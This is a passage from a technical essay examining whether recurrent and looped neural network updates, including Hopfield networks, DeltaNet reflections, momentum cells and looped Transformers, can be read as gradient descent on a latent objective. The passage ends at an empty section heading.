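The derivative of E with respect to vᵢ shows why symmetric weights matter. The integral contributes hᵢ, the input term contributes −cᵢ, and the quadratic term contributes −Σⱼ ½(Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ)vⱼ, which contains the average of the weights in the two directions. The flow contains only Wᵢⱼ. If W is symmetric, the average equals Wᵢⱼ, so dhᵢ/dt = −∂E/∂vᵢ.

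This is a gradient with respect to the outputs v, but the state is h. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂hᵢ = φ′(hᵢ) ∂E/∂vᵢ, so

dhᵢ/dt = −(1/φ′(hᵢ)) ∂E/∂hᵢ

The flow is a preconditioned gradient, with a positive diagonal preconditioner that changes with the state. E falls until the network stops moving.

The basic recurrent cell, h ← σ(Uh + Wx + b), has a similar energy if U is symmetric and the input is constant. Replacing W by U, c by Wx + b, φ by σ and v by h in the formula for E gives an energy whose negative gradient is z − σ⁻¹(h), where z = Uh + Wx + b. Because σ is increasing, each entry of the negative gradient has the same sign as the matching entry of the residual, σ(z) − h, so short steps along the residual lower the energy.

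### A proposition that seems to contradict Hopfield

Chen, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive probabilistic sampling in recurrent neural networks*, study the same circuit and state that, with two or more units, it is a gradient field if and only if W is zero. Their proof applies the symmetry test to pairs of different units. With equal decay rates, the test requires

Wᵢⱼ φ′(hⱼ) = Wⱼᵢ φ′(hᵢ)

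for all values of hᵢ and hⱼ. If we vary hⱼ and hold hᵢ still, the left side changes and the right side doesn't, unless Wᵢⱼ is zero. Wⱼᵢ must then be zero as well.

The argument constrains only the connections between different units. A self-connection adds Wᵢᵢφ(hᵢ) to the i-th entry of the flow. That term depends only on hᵢ, so it is the derivative of a function of hᵢ and affects only the diagonal of the Jacobian. If a network has only self-connections, its flow is therefore a plain gradient field. The correct condition is that W is diagonal, and the proposition holds as printed for networks without self-connections. The correction changes little in practice because a network whose units do not interact is of little use.

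The two results agree once we allow preconditioning. Consider two units joined by a weight of 1 in each direction, with the hyperbolic tangent as φ. At h = (0, 1), the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are about 0.42 and 1, so the flow is not a plain gradient even though W is symmetric. Multiplying each entry of the flow by φ′(hᵢ) undoes Hopfield's preconditioner. Both off-diagonal entries then equal φ′(h₁)φ′(h₂), or about 0.42, and the rescaled flow is a gradient. Chen and colleagues use "gradient" in the plain sense, which excludes every nonlinear circuit of this type whose units interact, whereas the preconditioned sense includes all such circuits with symmetric weights.

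Symmetric weights are sufficient for an energy but not necessary. If the weights between the two units are 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, a small change to E gives a valid energy. This works because changing the preconditioner and the other terms of E can offset the effect of multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number.

### Splitting off the rotation

Any square matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(J + Jᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(J − Jᵀ). For the shrunk rotation, the symmetric part of the residual's Jacobian is −I, which pulls the state h straight towards the origin. The antisymmetric part pushes the state at right angles to h, so in continuous time it doesn't change the squared length of h.

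Splitting a trained network's weights the same way and reading the symmetric part as its optimiser requires care, because even that part is only a preconditioned gradient. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues split the weights of networks they had trained to reproduce oscillators and chaotic systems within a small subspace of the hidden state. The standard formula gives two parts that each carry the state out of that subspace, so they had to use a constrained version. They also found that the asymmetry of the weights did not directly track how irreversible the resulting motion was, so the size of the antisymmetric weights is a poor measure of how far a network is from gradient descent.

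Asymmetry makes new behaviour possible. In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Aguilera, De Martino and colleagues (2025) chose asymmetric couplings that made 1,000 simulated units cycle through eight stored patterns. This cycling rules out an energy that always falls as the network runs.

### A metric made to order

A strict Lyapunov function for the flow dh/dt = d(h) is a continuously differentiable function E with ∇E·d < 0 wherever d is not zero, so E decreases whenever the state moves. The squared length of h is such a function when d is the residual of the shrunk rotation. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, proved that any flow with a strict Lyapunov function E is the gradient flow of E in some Riemannian metric, on the set of states where d is not zero.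 A Riemannian metric defines lengths and angles in a way that may vary from state to state, and the inverse of its matrix is the preconditioner.

To prove this, we build the metric from the flow. At each state, some directions leave E unchanged to first order, and d is not one of them. We can choose any lengths and angles for those directions, make d perpendicular to all of them, and set the squared length of d to the rate at which E falls. The flow then follows the direction of steepest descent by definition. *Convergence of Oja's online principal component flow* (2022) uses this construction to turn a neural learning rule into a gradient flow, after removing a finite number of equilibria.

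The shrunk rotation shows why the fixed points must be excluded. If E is half the squared length, the preconditioner at (10, 0) must turn the gradient (10, 0) into (10, −9). A symmetric matrix that does this has off-diagonal entries of −0.9. At (0, 10) it must turn (0, 10) into (9, 10), which requires off-diagonal entries of +0.9. The same two values are required at (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001), and at any smaller distance, so the preconditioner has no limit at the origin, which is the fixed point.

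Away from fixed points, then, "preconditioned gradient flow" means no more than "some function strictly falls". That is a low bar. If repeated updates bring every state to a fixed point h* at a geometric rate, the function

V(h) = ‖h − h*‖² + ‖F(h) − h*‖² + ‖F(F(h)) − h*‖² + …

falls at every step, because each update removes the first term. Its existence is a restatement of the fact that the loop converges. Surace and colleagues make a related complaint about brain theories. An unrestricted metric on n variables involves ½n(n + 1) free functions, which is 500,500 for a state with 1,000 entries, so a gradient model with a free metric predicts little about the path to the minimum.

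### Why a preconditioned gradient cannot spiral

The preconditioned reading can fail at fixed points. Suppose L has a minimum at h*, with Hessian H, and the preconditioner is continuous there with value P. Near h* the gradient is approximately H(h − h*), so the Jacobian of the residual update at h* is −PH. The product PH need not be symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P^½HP^½, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all real.

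Complex eigenvalues make nearby states spiral around the fixed point. The residual of the shrunk rotation has eigenvalues −1 ± 0.9i, so no choice of P and L can reproduce it near the origin. More generally, Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* proves that if the Jacobian at a fixed point is invertible and has a complex eigenvalue, no metric makes the residual the gradient of a twice continuously differentiable function on any neighbourhood of that point. Unlike the symmetry test, this eigenvalue test gives the same answer in any smooth coordinates.

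A linear flow is a gradient flow if its matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. If the metric is chosen to make these eigenvectors perpendicular, the flow is plain gradient descent in their coordinates. *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains* (Dietert, 2014) shows that when the flow describes how the state probabilities of a finite-state Markov chain evolve, both conditions are also necessary for it to be the gradient flow of any function in any metric.

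A researcher who has proposed a particular L can apply a stricter test. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, consider a sufficiently smooth flow and a sufficiently smooth L whose only critical point is a minimum with invertible H. They prove that some smooth metric makes the flow a gradient flow of L if L falls along the flow everywhere except at the minimum, the flow stops at the minimum, and HJ is symmetric and negative definite there, where J is the Jacobian of the flow. The third update above fails the last condition for the squared length, although it lowers the squared length at every step and has real eigenvalues. H is a multiple of the identity for the squared length, so HJ is asymmetric because J is. The update is a preconditioned gradient of another function, so a researcher who relied on the steady fall in the squared length would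 have chosen the wrong objective.

The function's minimum also has to be well behaved. Surace and colleagues give the example of the flow dx/dt = −x and the function x⁴, which decreases along the flow everywhere except at 0. To write this flow as preconditioned gradient descent on x⁴, the preconditioner would have to be 1/(4x²), which is infinite at the minimum. The function x² avoids this problem because its preconditioner for the same flow is the constant 1/2.

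### Spirals with momentum

Momentum can produce a spiral because it stores a second quantity, a decaying sum p of past gradients. *MomentumRNN* adds such a quantity to a recurrent cell. For the one-dimensional loss ½h², with a step size of 1.81 and a momentum coefficient of 0.81, starting from h = 10 and p = 0 gives h = −8.1, −8.1, 6.561 and 6.561 over the next four steps. The update of the pair (h, p) has eigenvalues ±0.9i, the same as the shrunk rotation, so a linear change of coordinates turns one into the other.

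Any update in the plane that rotates by an angle θ and shrinks by a factor r is momentum descent on ½h² in suitable coordinates, with momentum coefficient r² and step size 1 + r² − 2r cos θ. A complex eigenvalue therefore means the update can't be a preconditioned gradient step on the full hidden state, but it could still come from an optimiser that stores its momentum variable p in part of that state.

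With larger states, the momentum reading again puts some limits on how the network can behave. If all directions share one momentum coefficient μ, every oscillating pattern near a minimum must shrink by the same factor, √μ, at each step. A network whose oscillations die out at different rates would need a separate coefficient for each rate.

### The length of a step

Lyapunov functions and Hopfield's energy apply to continuous flows, while a recurrent network takes steps of finite length. For a plain gradient update, L falls at every step that moves the state if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of F are above −1 everywhere. These eigenvalues equal 1 minus the curvatures of L, so the condition keeps every curvature below 2. The sign flip has eigenvalue −1, so it just fails the condition. For a preconditioned gradient, the same bound at a minimum ensures that the update lowers L from any other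 state close enough to that minimum.

Symmetric weights do not remove this limit. Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Points*, point out that a symmetric Hopfield network of binary units can alternate between two states forever if all units update at once. For example, if two units each copy the other, the state (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1) and then returns to (1, −1). If the units update one at a time instead, the first copies the second and the network stays at (−1, −1). Symmetric weights rule out longer cycles, but Kumar and colleagues construct asymmetric networks whose cycle length grows faster than any power of the number of units.

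Sideways motion further limits the step size. Suppose the residual has an inward component equal to the state's distance from the origin and a sideways component three times as large. The continuous flow reduces the state's squared length, but a full step lands three times as far from the origin as it started. Only steps shorter than 0.2 of the full residual reduce the length. Proving that the continuous flow descends therefore doesn't prove that the network's discrete updates do.

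### Frozen targets

As the sign flip showed earlier, any update is a gradient step of size 1 if its own output serves as a frozen target. The loss at step t is then

Lₜ(h) = ½‖h − F(hₜ)‖²

where hₜ is the current state.

This loss cannot show progress across steps, because each step has its own loss function. In the 90-degree rotation, a state at (10, 0) has a frozen loss of 100 before the update and 0 after it. The next update has a new target, so the loss starts at 100 again. The change within each step looks like perfect optimisation, even though the state is only circling the origin.

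If the target moves with h, a single function, ½‖h − F(h)‖², covers all steps. It stays at 100 for the rotation and falls from 90.5 to about 73.3 in the first step of the shrunk rotation, so it distinguishes circling from settling. But its gradient is (I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h)), where J is now the Jacobian of F, and the frozen version omits the factor (I − J)ᵀ. The function also falls for any update that brings all pairs of states closer by a fixed factor, whether or not the update follows a gradient.

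Another construction gives every system an energy by doubling its state. Scurria and colleagues pair the state z with a copy z′ and define the energy −(z − z′)·f((z + z′)/2), where f is the original flow. One copy descends this energy and the other ascends it. They use the construction to compute exact training gradients, and it is sound for that purpose. But it gives no evidence that the original system optimises something, because if the copies start out equal, both follow the original flow and the energy stays at zero.

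Reading an update as a gradient step becomes a substantive claim when a single loss must account for the update at every hidden state, with the input held fixed. The symmetry test then applies again, and rotations fail it. The delta rule meets the requirement even though its loss changes from token to token, because each token's key and value determine the loss independently of the memory S. The gradient of that loss therefore gives the correction for every possible S, including values the layer has never held.

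If researchers allow preconditioning, they have to restrict the preconditioner P in advance, or the gradient reading again makes no testable prediction. Surace and colleagues suggest deriving the metric from a principle that does not depend on the observed motion, such as treating all units of the same type alike. For a recurrent network, researchers could require P to be constant or, like Hopfield's, to depend only on each unit's own activity. In a loop, L and the rule for P would also have to stay the same on every pass. Researchers could then test the reading by setting the hidden state to a value they had not used to choose L or the rule for P, and comparing the network's next step with −P∇L.

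## Tracking state with steps that make no progress on the loss

A delta-rule update is a gradient step for any value of b, but b determines whether the step lowers the loss. With a key of length 1, the step multiplies the error v − Sk by 1 − b and the loss by (1 − b)². At b = 1 the error vanishes and, as *SWGDN* (2026) points out, the memory returns exactly v for that key. When b is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots and the error changes sign. At b = 2 the error is as large as before, so the loss is unchanged.

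If the target v is 0, the update is S ← S(I − b k kᵀ), which changes only the part of S that lies along k.

| b | Error multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Part of S along k, when v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | halves |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | disappears |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | halves and changes sign |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | changes sign (a reflection) |

The matrix I − b k kᵀ has eigenvalue 1 − b along k and 1 in every perpendicular direction. A negative eigenvalue therefore means b is above 1 and the step overshoots.

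### Parity

State tracking means working out the current state of a system from a list of changes, as when working out a chess position from the moves played. The simplest case is parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

A single number h is enough to track whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. It starts at 1. With key 1 and target 0, the loss is ½h² and the delta rule is h ← (1 − b)h, where b is the step size. The step size b is 2 for each 1 in the string, which flips the sign of h, and 0 for each 0, which leaves h unchanged. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 takes h to −1, −1, 1 and −1. The final state is negative, so the number of ones is odd. The loss is ½ at the start and after every bit.

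Lowering the loss would make the answer worse. With b = 1.9 for each 1, the state still changes sign but shrinks to about 0.12 after 20 ones and 0.00003 after 100, and rounding eventually destroys it. With b = 1, the first 1 takes the loss to its minimum and permanently erases the count.

DeltaNet layers start from S = 0, and a target of 0 would keep the state there. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a recurrence that avoids this by replacing h with 1 − h on each input of 1, so the state alternates between 0 and 1. This is a delta-rule step with b = 2 and target ½. The state is always ½ away from its target, so the loss stays at ⅛.

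### Negative eigenvalues in theory and in training

Grazzi and colleagues proved that a DeltaNet of any fixed depth cannot solve parity when b stays in its usual range, from 0 to 1. Their theorem covers linear recurrent networks, in which each layer multiplies its state by a matrix computed from the token and then adds a term. With finite precision, such a network can solve parity at every length only if some layer's matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Otherwise, on a string of ones, the state eventually settles or grows steadily in one direction. In finite precision the output then stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

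The proof assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a Gated DeltaNet, with b between 0 and 1, that determines whether a string of identical symbols has even length. The construction relies on rounding, so the theorem does not strictly apply to real hardware.

Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of b in DeltaNet and made a similar change to Mamba, which scales each entry of its state separately. They trained the models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. In the arithmetic tasks, the model has to compute the value of an expression modulo 5. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Each score is the best of three runs.

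| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |

With the wider range, both designs solve parity, but on arithmetic without brackets it helps DeltaNet far more than Mamba. DeltaNet's median run on that task scored 0.826. Mamba can flip the sign of an entry but cannot swap two entries, and many state-tracking tasks need swaps.

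### Swaps, permutations and extra steps

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the key k = (1, −1)/√2, for which the reflection I − 2k kᵀ swaps the two entries of the state. If S = (3, 7) and the target is 0, a step with b = 2 gives (7, 3). The loss for this key is a quarter of the squared difference between the entries, so it is 4 both before and after the swap. A step with b = 1 would lower the loss to 0 by replacing both entries with their average, giving (5, 5), but the state would no longer show which number was in which place.

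Any rearrangement of m objects can be made with at most m − 1 swaps. For example, swapping the first two entries of (3, 7, 9) and then the last two gives (7, 3, 9) and then (7, 9, 3), which cycles all three entries. Geometrically, each swap is a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors.

Each swap is a gradient step on its own squared error, but the two together are not a gradient step on any function, because the matrix that turns (3, 7, 9) into (7, 9, 3) is not symmetric. Preconditioning does not change this, because three repetitions return every state to its starting point, as four did for the 90-degree rotation.

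We can predict from these facts how many delta steps a task needs per token. Grazzi and colleagues tested this on the group S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. When each token was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range generalised only slightly beyond its training length. When each token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, which can take up to four swaps, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30.

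Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, started from the reading that DeltaNet takes one gradient step per token and designed a layer that takes several. Each step has its own key, value and b, which is essential because two steps with the same key and value multiply the error by (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), the same as a single step of size b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂. Repeating a step can lower the loss of one pair further, but one step of the right size could do the same. Steps with different keys can build rearrangements that no single step can.

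Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. To generalise reliably, the models needed two steps per token for three objects and four for five objects (S₅), as the swap count predicts. With b between 0 and 1, they failed even at the training lengths, however many steps they took. Steps with b in this range cannot raise their own loss and usually lower it, so too little descent can't explain the failure.

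Two groups needed fewer steps than the swap count suggests. Models generalised with two steps on both S₄, the rearrangements of four objects, and A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Both groups can be represented as rotations in three dimensions, and any such rotation can be made from two reflections. Siems and colleagues found signs of this solution in a model trained on S₄. In one head, both values of b were close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the keys.

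In a small experiment, Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained one-layer networks whose state changes only by exact reflections. These are delta steps with b = 2 and target 0, so no step can lower the inner loss. With four reflections per token on an S₅ task, the median run had perfect accuracy at 512 tokens after training on sequences of 32. Adding a learned vector to the state at each token, as linear recurrent networks normally do, left accuracy perfect at 32 tokens but cut it to 20% at 512. Three reflections per token were too few to learn the task even at the training length.

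Howe's networks needed three reflections for S₄, while DeltaProduct needed two. Howe's networks had to report the position of one object, but DeltaProduct had to identify the whole rearrangement. Howe argues that two reflections can be enough only when the output is the whole rearrangement. Even with reflections, the median run still failed at counting modulo 3.

### The defence of the gradient reading

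A reflection is still a gradient step, only with an unusual step size. The code of Grazzi and colleagues doubles both the term that writes the new value and the term that erases the old one, so the update remains b times the negative gradient of the same squared error. The loss also helps explain why the layer is stable. With b between 0 and 2, the factor 1 − b never exceeds 1 in size, so repeated multiplication by these matrices cannot make the state grow without bound.

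If we accept this defence, the objective no longer explains why the step is useful. Normally, a gradient step is useful because it lowers the loss. In the parity and swap examples, the loss is the same before and after the step, and the step size that minimises it destroys information the task requires. The loss determines the direction of the reflection, but the step goes twice as far as the minimum because of what the task requires.

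*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) derives DeltaNet from a gradient flow, in which the memory moves continuously downhill on the squared error. The delta rule approximates the flow by following its initial direction in a straight line for a time b. Along the exact flow, the error shrinks by a factor e^(−t), which is always positive, so the memory approaches its target without crossing it. A delta step with b = 0.5 has the same effect as following the flow for about 0.69 units of time. No such time exists for a reflection, because it requires the straight-line step to overshoot the target.

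Choosing another objective does not solve the problem, because two flips restore the original state, so no function of the state can decrease on both. The objective could change from token to token, but it would then have to change whenever the task required it, and the explanation for the updates would come from the task rather than from gradient descent.

Other constructions even use steps that raise the loss. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that a four-layer DeltaNet can simulate any weighted finite automaton, a machine that computes a number by multiplying together one matrix per input symbol. The layer that does the arithmetic uses only steps of the form I − b k kᵀ, so every target is 0. One of its operations adds one entry of the state to another, which lengthens some states. Steps with unit keys and b between 0 and 2 never lengthen a state, so at least one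 step must move the memory further from its target.

### State tracking in language models

The experiments above mostly gave networks the correct state after every token, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned rearrangements of five variables into Python sessions with occasional print statements, and trained 280-million-parameter models to predict the text. DeltaNet with b up to 2 learned the task and generalised to longer sessions in all five runs. Neither DeltaNet with b up to 1 nor a Transformer learned it reliably.

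In the successful model, a single head consistently set b to about 2. Siems and colleagues then gradually lowered the maximum b of each head in turn from 2 to 1. The predictions got worse only when they did this to that head, because the change moved its steps from leaving the inner loss unchanged towards minimising it. A network can sometimes adapt to a lower maximum if it is trained with one, but the models trained with b up to 1 also failed.

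Some kinds of tracking do not need overshooting steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests variables that never change, take new values, increase by a given amount modulo some number, or swap values. Gated DeltaNet models with 275 million parameters, trained on 8 to 256 assignments, solved the first three kinds at up to 64,000 assignments, whether b ranged up to 1 or up to 2. On swaps, models with b up to 2 generalised to about ten times the training length, while models with b up to 1 got worse immediately beyond it.

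Ordinary pretraining has not produced the same ability. On StateBench's swaps, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid scored at chance at every length, although its Gated DeltaNet layers allow negative eigenvalues. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two kinds of task, but fell to chance on increments and swaps once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The wider range has also made little difference to general language modelling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The wider range improved predictions on code and mathematics at both sizes, but average benchmark accuracy fell from 46.1% to 45.8% for the smaller model and from 53.1% to 52.4% for the larger one. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) found that the wider range neither helped nor hurt language modelling and retrieval at 1.3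 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues adopted it for Olmo Hybrid because of the theory, but their comparisons showed very similar scaling without it. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not use it.

DeltaProduct's extra steps improved language modelling modestly over DeltaNet at equal parameter counts. Siems and colleagues suggest that the extra steps help the layer forget, so state tracking may not be the reason for the gain. Clearing a 128-dimensional memory takes DeltaNet 128 tokens, but DeltaProduct with three steps per token needs only about 43. These erasing steps use b = 1 and a target of 0, so each one minimises its loss.

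Better optimisation and negative eigenvalues appear to help separately. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) adjusts each step using information about past keys, much as MesaNet's regression does. At 340 million parameters, widening the range of b improved retrieval in the ordinary delta-rule models, but preconditioning improved it more. The preconditioned model learned no negative eigenvalues, though its design allowed them.

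## Experiments that build recurrent cells from optimiser parts

If a hidden-state update is a gradient step, building a better optimiser into the update should improve the network. Several groups have tested this by adding momentum, adaptive scaling or a step-size schedule to an update and training the resulting network. Many of the new designs outperform the ones they modify. But an added optimiser part also changes how long the network retains information, how it scales its inputs or how many parameters it has, any of which could explain the gain.

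### Momentum in a recurrent cell

Nguyen and colleagues introduced MomentumRNN in 2020. They rewrite the recurrent cell as h ← φ(h + u), with u = U⁻¹Wx, and treat −u as the gradient. This gradient does not depend on h, so the corresponding loss has no minimum that momentum could help reach faster, and the loss changes with every input. In Titans, by contrast, momentum accumulates gradients of a squared error that depends on the memory.

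The momentum cell is

p ← μp − su and h ← φ(h − p)

where μ is the momentum coefficient and s the step size. Setting v = −Up gives the form that Nguyen and colleagues train:

v ← μv + sWx and h ← σ(Uh + v)

The hidden state does not affect v, which is a fading sum of past inputs. An input from k steps ago has weight sμᵏ. The momentum cell is therefore an ordinary recurrent cell that receives a smoothed version of its input. With μ = 0.6, a typical value in the experiments, an input's weight falls below 1% of its original value after ten steps.

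Nguyen and colleagues argue that momentum also makes the cell easier to train. Training sends the gradient of the outer loss backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by a matrix that combines U with the slope of σ. If these matrices shrink the gradient, almost none of it reaches the early steps, so the network can't learn from distant inputs. To show that momentum reduces this problem, they eliminate v, so that each new state is written in terms of the previous two, and differentiate with respect to the more recent one. This adds μ times the slope of σ⁻¹ to U in every matrix. When σ is the hyperbolic tangent, the slope of σ⁻¹ is at least 1, so the added term outweighs U when U is small.

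The calculation leaves out the effect of the older state, which partly cancels the added term. Consider a cell with a single number as its state, no nonlinearity, U = 0.5 and μ = 0.6. By this calculation, each step multiplies the gradient by 1.1, so it reaches 6.7 after 20 steps. The exact derivative is about 0.0002. Without momentum it would be about 0.000001, so momentum only slows the decay.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured gradients in trained networks and found that the gradients vanished without momentum but not with it. These networks had an orthogonal matrix U, which preserves the length of every vector, so an argument that relies on U being small cannot explain the difference.

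### Momentum cells without momentum

The best-known results come from permuted MNIST, in which a network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and then identifies the digit. An LSTM with 256 hidden units scored about 92.3%. Adding momentum raised this to 94.72%, and a version based on the optimiser Adam reached 95.05%. The best score, 95.38%, came from a version based on RMSProp, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. Nguyen and colleagues averaged their own models over five runs and tuned the added settings by grid search, but took the LSTM scores from earlier papers, so some of the gap may reflect better tuning.

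The winning RMSProp cell has no momentum, and its running average discards 99% of its content at every step. The cell therefore divides each input signal by roughly that signal's own size, which keeps little more than the sign. A signal a tenth as large as the ones before it still comes out at about 0.7, compared with 1 for a full-sized signal. RMSProp normally divides by the typical size of the gradient over many steps.

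On other tasks, too, the grid search chose settings that removed much of what made the optimisers distinctive. In language modelling on the Penn Treebank, the "momentum" model, with μ set to zero, reached a perplexity of 58.62, against 59.71 for the LSTM. That left only the factor s = 0.6, which the trained matrix W could have absorbed. Another variant used Nesterov's method, which raises the momentum coefficient over time, and reset the coefficient at regular intervals. On the Penn Treebank and on speech prediction, the chosen interval was two steps, so the coefficient alternated between 0 and 0.25 and never approached the high values that make Nesterov's method fast.

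The speech results are the strongest evidence for the momentum cell, because Nguyen and colleagues trained the LSTM themselves. Momentum cut the mean squared error from 9.37 to 5.87 at the same parameter count, whereas RMSProp barely helped (9.17). On the Penn Treebank, the Adam and RMSProp versions did worse than the LSTM. Nguyen and colleagues say this is expected because different tasks need different optimisers. That explanation would fit any pattern of scores, so the pattern does not support the gradient reading.

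### From recurrent cells to the depth of a Transformer

*How Does Momentum Benefit Deep Neural Networks Architecture Design?* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from recurrent cells to Transformers and to neural ordinary differential equations, in which the state changes continuously. *Learning POD of Complex Dynamics Using Heavy-ball Neural ODEs* (2022) describes the continuous version as the limit of MomentumRNN. According to *AdamNODEs* (2022), which adds Adam's scaling, the momentum in these continuous models often grows too fast and makes the state blow up. *MomentumSMoE* (2024) added momentum to mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters.

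In *YuriiFormer*, Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) apply the idea to ordinary Transformers, where each layer is a "step" with its own weights. They interpret attention and the per-token layers as gradients of two energies and replace plain gradient descent with Nesterov's method. In a 12-layer model trained on web text, this lowered the validation loss from 2.990 to 2.920. But the momentum model also learns a separate set of token embeddings to initialise its velocity, which adds 38.6 million parameters not counted in the stated model size of 124 million. They describe optimisers as "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

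Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, supply the missing control for parameter count. They widened an ordinary Transformer until it had as many parameters as their best momentum model. On a dataset of short children's stories, the extra width closed about 40% of the gap in loss, so extra parameters explain some of the gain from momentum but not most of it. The remaining gap was about 0.018, and the standard deviation across three seeds was below 0.003 for each of the two original designs.

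Gai and colleagues also tested momentum and adaptive scaling separately. On web text, momentum alone reduced the loss from 3.008 to 2.945, while RMSProp-style scaling alone raised it slightly, to 3.015. On permuted MNIST, scaling had done better than momentum. A likely reason for the difference is that the web-text models normalise each update after scaling it, which cancels any uniform change in size.

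Their explanation for the benefit of momentum does not require a latent objective. A second stream that carries past updates makes each new state depend on the previous two, which gives the network a richer filter over depth than a single stream can. This would hold even if the layers' outputs were not gradients of anything. The best-controlled result in this line of work is therefore good evidence that a second stream with fading memory helps, but weak evidence that Transformer layers perform gradient descent.

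### A loop as a read, a target and a write

Huang and colleagues apply the optimiser view to loops in a more systematic way, and their version makes a prediction that an experiment can test. They describe each pass through the loop in four steps:

1. A matrix H reads the hidden state Y, giving o = HY + b, where b can carry information from the input.
2. The shared block turns this into a target, t = B(o).
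3. A local loss compares o with t.
4. An optimiser rule turns the gradient of that loss into an update of Y.

With the inner-product loss −o·t, step size η and weight decay Λ, the update is

Y ← (I − ηΛ)Y + ηHᵀt

The derivation holds H, b and t fixed, even in designs that compute H from the current state. A fixed target can fit any block, but the matrix that writes to the state should be the transpose of the matrix that reads it, because, by the chain rule, the gradient of a loss on HY with respect to Y begins with Hᵀ.

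Two published designs break this rule. One, Parcae, uses y ← B(Ay + c), where c carries the input and A is a diagonal matrix of trained decay factors between 0 and 1. It applies A when it reads the state but not when it writes back to it. The aligned version, y ← A B(Ay + c), applies A at both steps.

The other design, from *Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026), keeps several parallel copies of the hidden state, called streams. On each pass, the block receives a weighted sum of the streams, and a separate set of weights controls how much of its output is added to each stream. The aligned version uses the same weights for both.

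### Testing the transpose rule

Huang and colleagues trained looped models on about 281 billion tokens. Each model has ten distinct layers, four of which run three times. Training one takes as much computation as training an 18-layer Transformer with about 5 billion parameters, but the looped model has 56% as many parameters. Alignment raised average accuracy on six commonsense tests from 59.14% to 59.29% for Parcae and from 58.93% to 59.47% for Hyperloop. It also lowered both models' training loss and cut perplexity on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 7.71 to 7.41 for Parcae and from 7.68 to 7.35 for Hyperloop.

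Every run used the same random seed, so the experiment does not show how much the scores vary between runs. Scores on individual tests changed much more than the averages. In Hyperloop, alignment lowered accuracy on the harder set of ARC science questions by 3.25 points and raised it on the easier set by 3.16. A gain of 0.15 points could easily be chance. The drop in Lambada perplexity is more convincing because it is similar in both designs.

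In Parcae, alignment does not restrict what the model can compute. If we write the aligned state as y = Aw, the aligned update becomes

w ← B(A²w + c)

This is ordinary Parcae with each decay factor squared. The factors can take any value between 0 and 1, and so can their squares. The trained matrices that inject the input and read the final state can compensate for the remaining changes. The two versions can therefore represent the same functions, apart from the scale of the random starting state. Any real gain must come from how training proceeds, for example because the squared factors start at smaller values.

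The original designs also take gradient steps if we allow preconditioning. For Parcae, the gradient of the frozen-target loss is −At, and multiplying it by A⁻¹ gives −t, which produces the original update. In Hyperloop, all read and write weights are positive, so multiplying each stream's gradient by the ratio of its write weight to its read weight also produces the original update. The experiment therefore compares plain gradient steps with preconditioned ones, so a gain from alignment cannot show that following a gradient is better than not following one.

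Tying Hyperloop's read and write weights also halves the maximum write weight, because the original read weights lie between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2. The smaller writes could make the loop more stable even if the two sets of weights didn't match. Tying also removes about 49,000 parameters, but the model has nearly 3 billion, so a direct effect of model size is unlikely.

### OperLoop

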